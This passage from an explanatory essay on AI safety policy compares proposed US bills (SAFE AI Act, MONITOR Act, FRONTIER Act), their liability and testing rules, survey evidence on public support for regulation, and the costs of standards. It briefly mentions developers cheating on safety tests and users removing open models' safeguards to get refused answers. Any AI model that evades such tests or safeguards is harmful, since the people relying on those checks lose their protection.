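| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
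|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | The model meets government safety standards | The developer gets approval | No binding federal safety standard |
| Liability | Developers pay for unintended actions their models take against third parties | – | – |

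The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing misalignment. It would have models tested before a company uses them internally as well as before it sells them, so it would cover systems that customers can't influence. Its liability rule targets harm to outsiders, which buyers have little reason to consider. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The sponsors' press release also lists civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, and by then developers will have replaced their current models several times.

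Lawmakers also have to decide which models and which dangers a rule covers. The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The number of calculations is easy to measure, but as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The $1 billion threshold is a thousandth of the loss in the example of A and B, so the bill would have covered accidents small enough for society to survive and learn from.

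An older bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require government testing before release and impose fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A year of fines at that minimum comes to $365 million, slightly more than B's maker spends on safety. That may deter a developer from skipping the tests, which would be easy to detect, but it would be too small to deter one that expects to cheat on them without being caught.

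None of these bills is close to becoming law. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer but none had reached the floor. Of the three newer proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

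A legal standard faces the same measurement problem as a safety rating. Bengio and colleagues warn that it has become harder to test models reliably before release. But a regulator can demand access that a rating company has to ask for, including access to unreleased models and internal records.

### Buyers and citizens

Someone who won't pay extra for a safer chatbot may still sincerely want a law that makes every chatbot safer, because their own purchase changes only the model they use.

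The best evidence on what citizens want comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents' average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.40 in the United States and lowest in India, at 4.77, which is still above the midpoint of 4.

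Each respondent then compared nine pairs of hypothetical rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each rule aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule if it aimed to protect safety rather than promote innovation. Who made the rule and whether it applied nationally or internationally each had about a quarter as much effect.

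The 12 points understate the preference for safety, because in three-sevenths of the pairs both rules had the same aim. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety rule about 60% of the time and the innovation rule about 40%. In China, the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance.

Respondents could choose the safer rule without accepting a higher bill or a slower assistant, so the experiment can't show what they would give up for safety. The questions also didn't mention catastrophic misalignment, and someone thinking about AI in the workplace may have had job losses in mind. Still, the results show that many people want governments to put safety first, including in the United States, where no federal law yet does so for advanced AI.

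Support might shrink once people saw the cost, just as people offered less in one of the road safety surveys when the payment was a compulsory tax. A better test would be to ask some people whether they would pay $30 a year extra for a safer model, and others whether they would vote for a law that added $30 a year to everyone's subscription. If many more said yes to the law, that would suggest that people are reluctant to pay individually because of a coordination problem rather than a lack of concern. Researchers do not appear to have run this test on AI users.

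### What could go wrong with a standard

Established companies could shape a standard to their own advantage. They might welcome strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford. For example, a requirement that costs $300 million a year comes to $30 per subscriber for a company with ten million subscribers, but $300 for one with a million. They might also promote weak rules to prevent stronger ones. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it put the company's business interests first. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

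Lawmakers can limit both dangers. According to a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the original FRONTIER Act would spare smaller companies by covering only developers that invest heavily in AI research. If industry weakens a federal law, all three current proposals would still let states pass stronger ones.

Standards may also keep useful products from the people who want them. Suppose that testing delays each new model by two months, and that the new model is worth $10 a month more than the old one to each of ten million users. Each delay then costs users $200 million. A standard that prevents $1 billion of expected damage a year and costs $300 million a year to meet is still worth having with three such delays a year, but not with four. Since developers release models every few months, a regulator would have to test quickly or save the full procedure for models that are much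 more capable than the last.

Higher prices or more refusals could push customers towards open models. Higher prices alone probably wouldn't make many customers switch, since most of the work on OpenRouter goes to closed models even though they already cost much more. More refusals might, because users who remove an open model's safeguards can get answers that a closed model won't give.

A standard could cover many of those customers if it also applied to the companies that host open models. Congress did something similar when it made mortgage lenders enforce the requirement to buy flood insurance. But this wouldn't cover people who download a model and run it on their own computers, and a developer can't recall a downloaded model that later proves dangerous.
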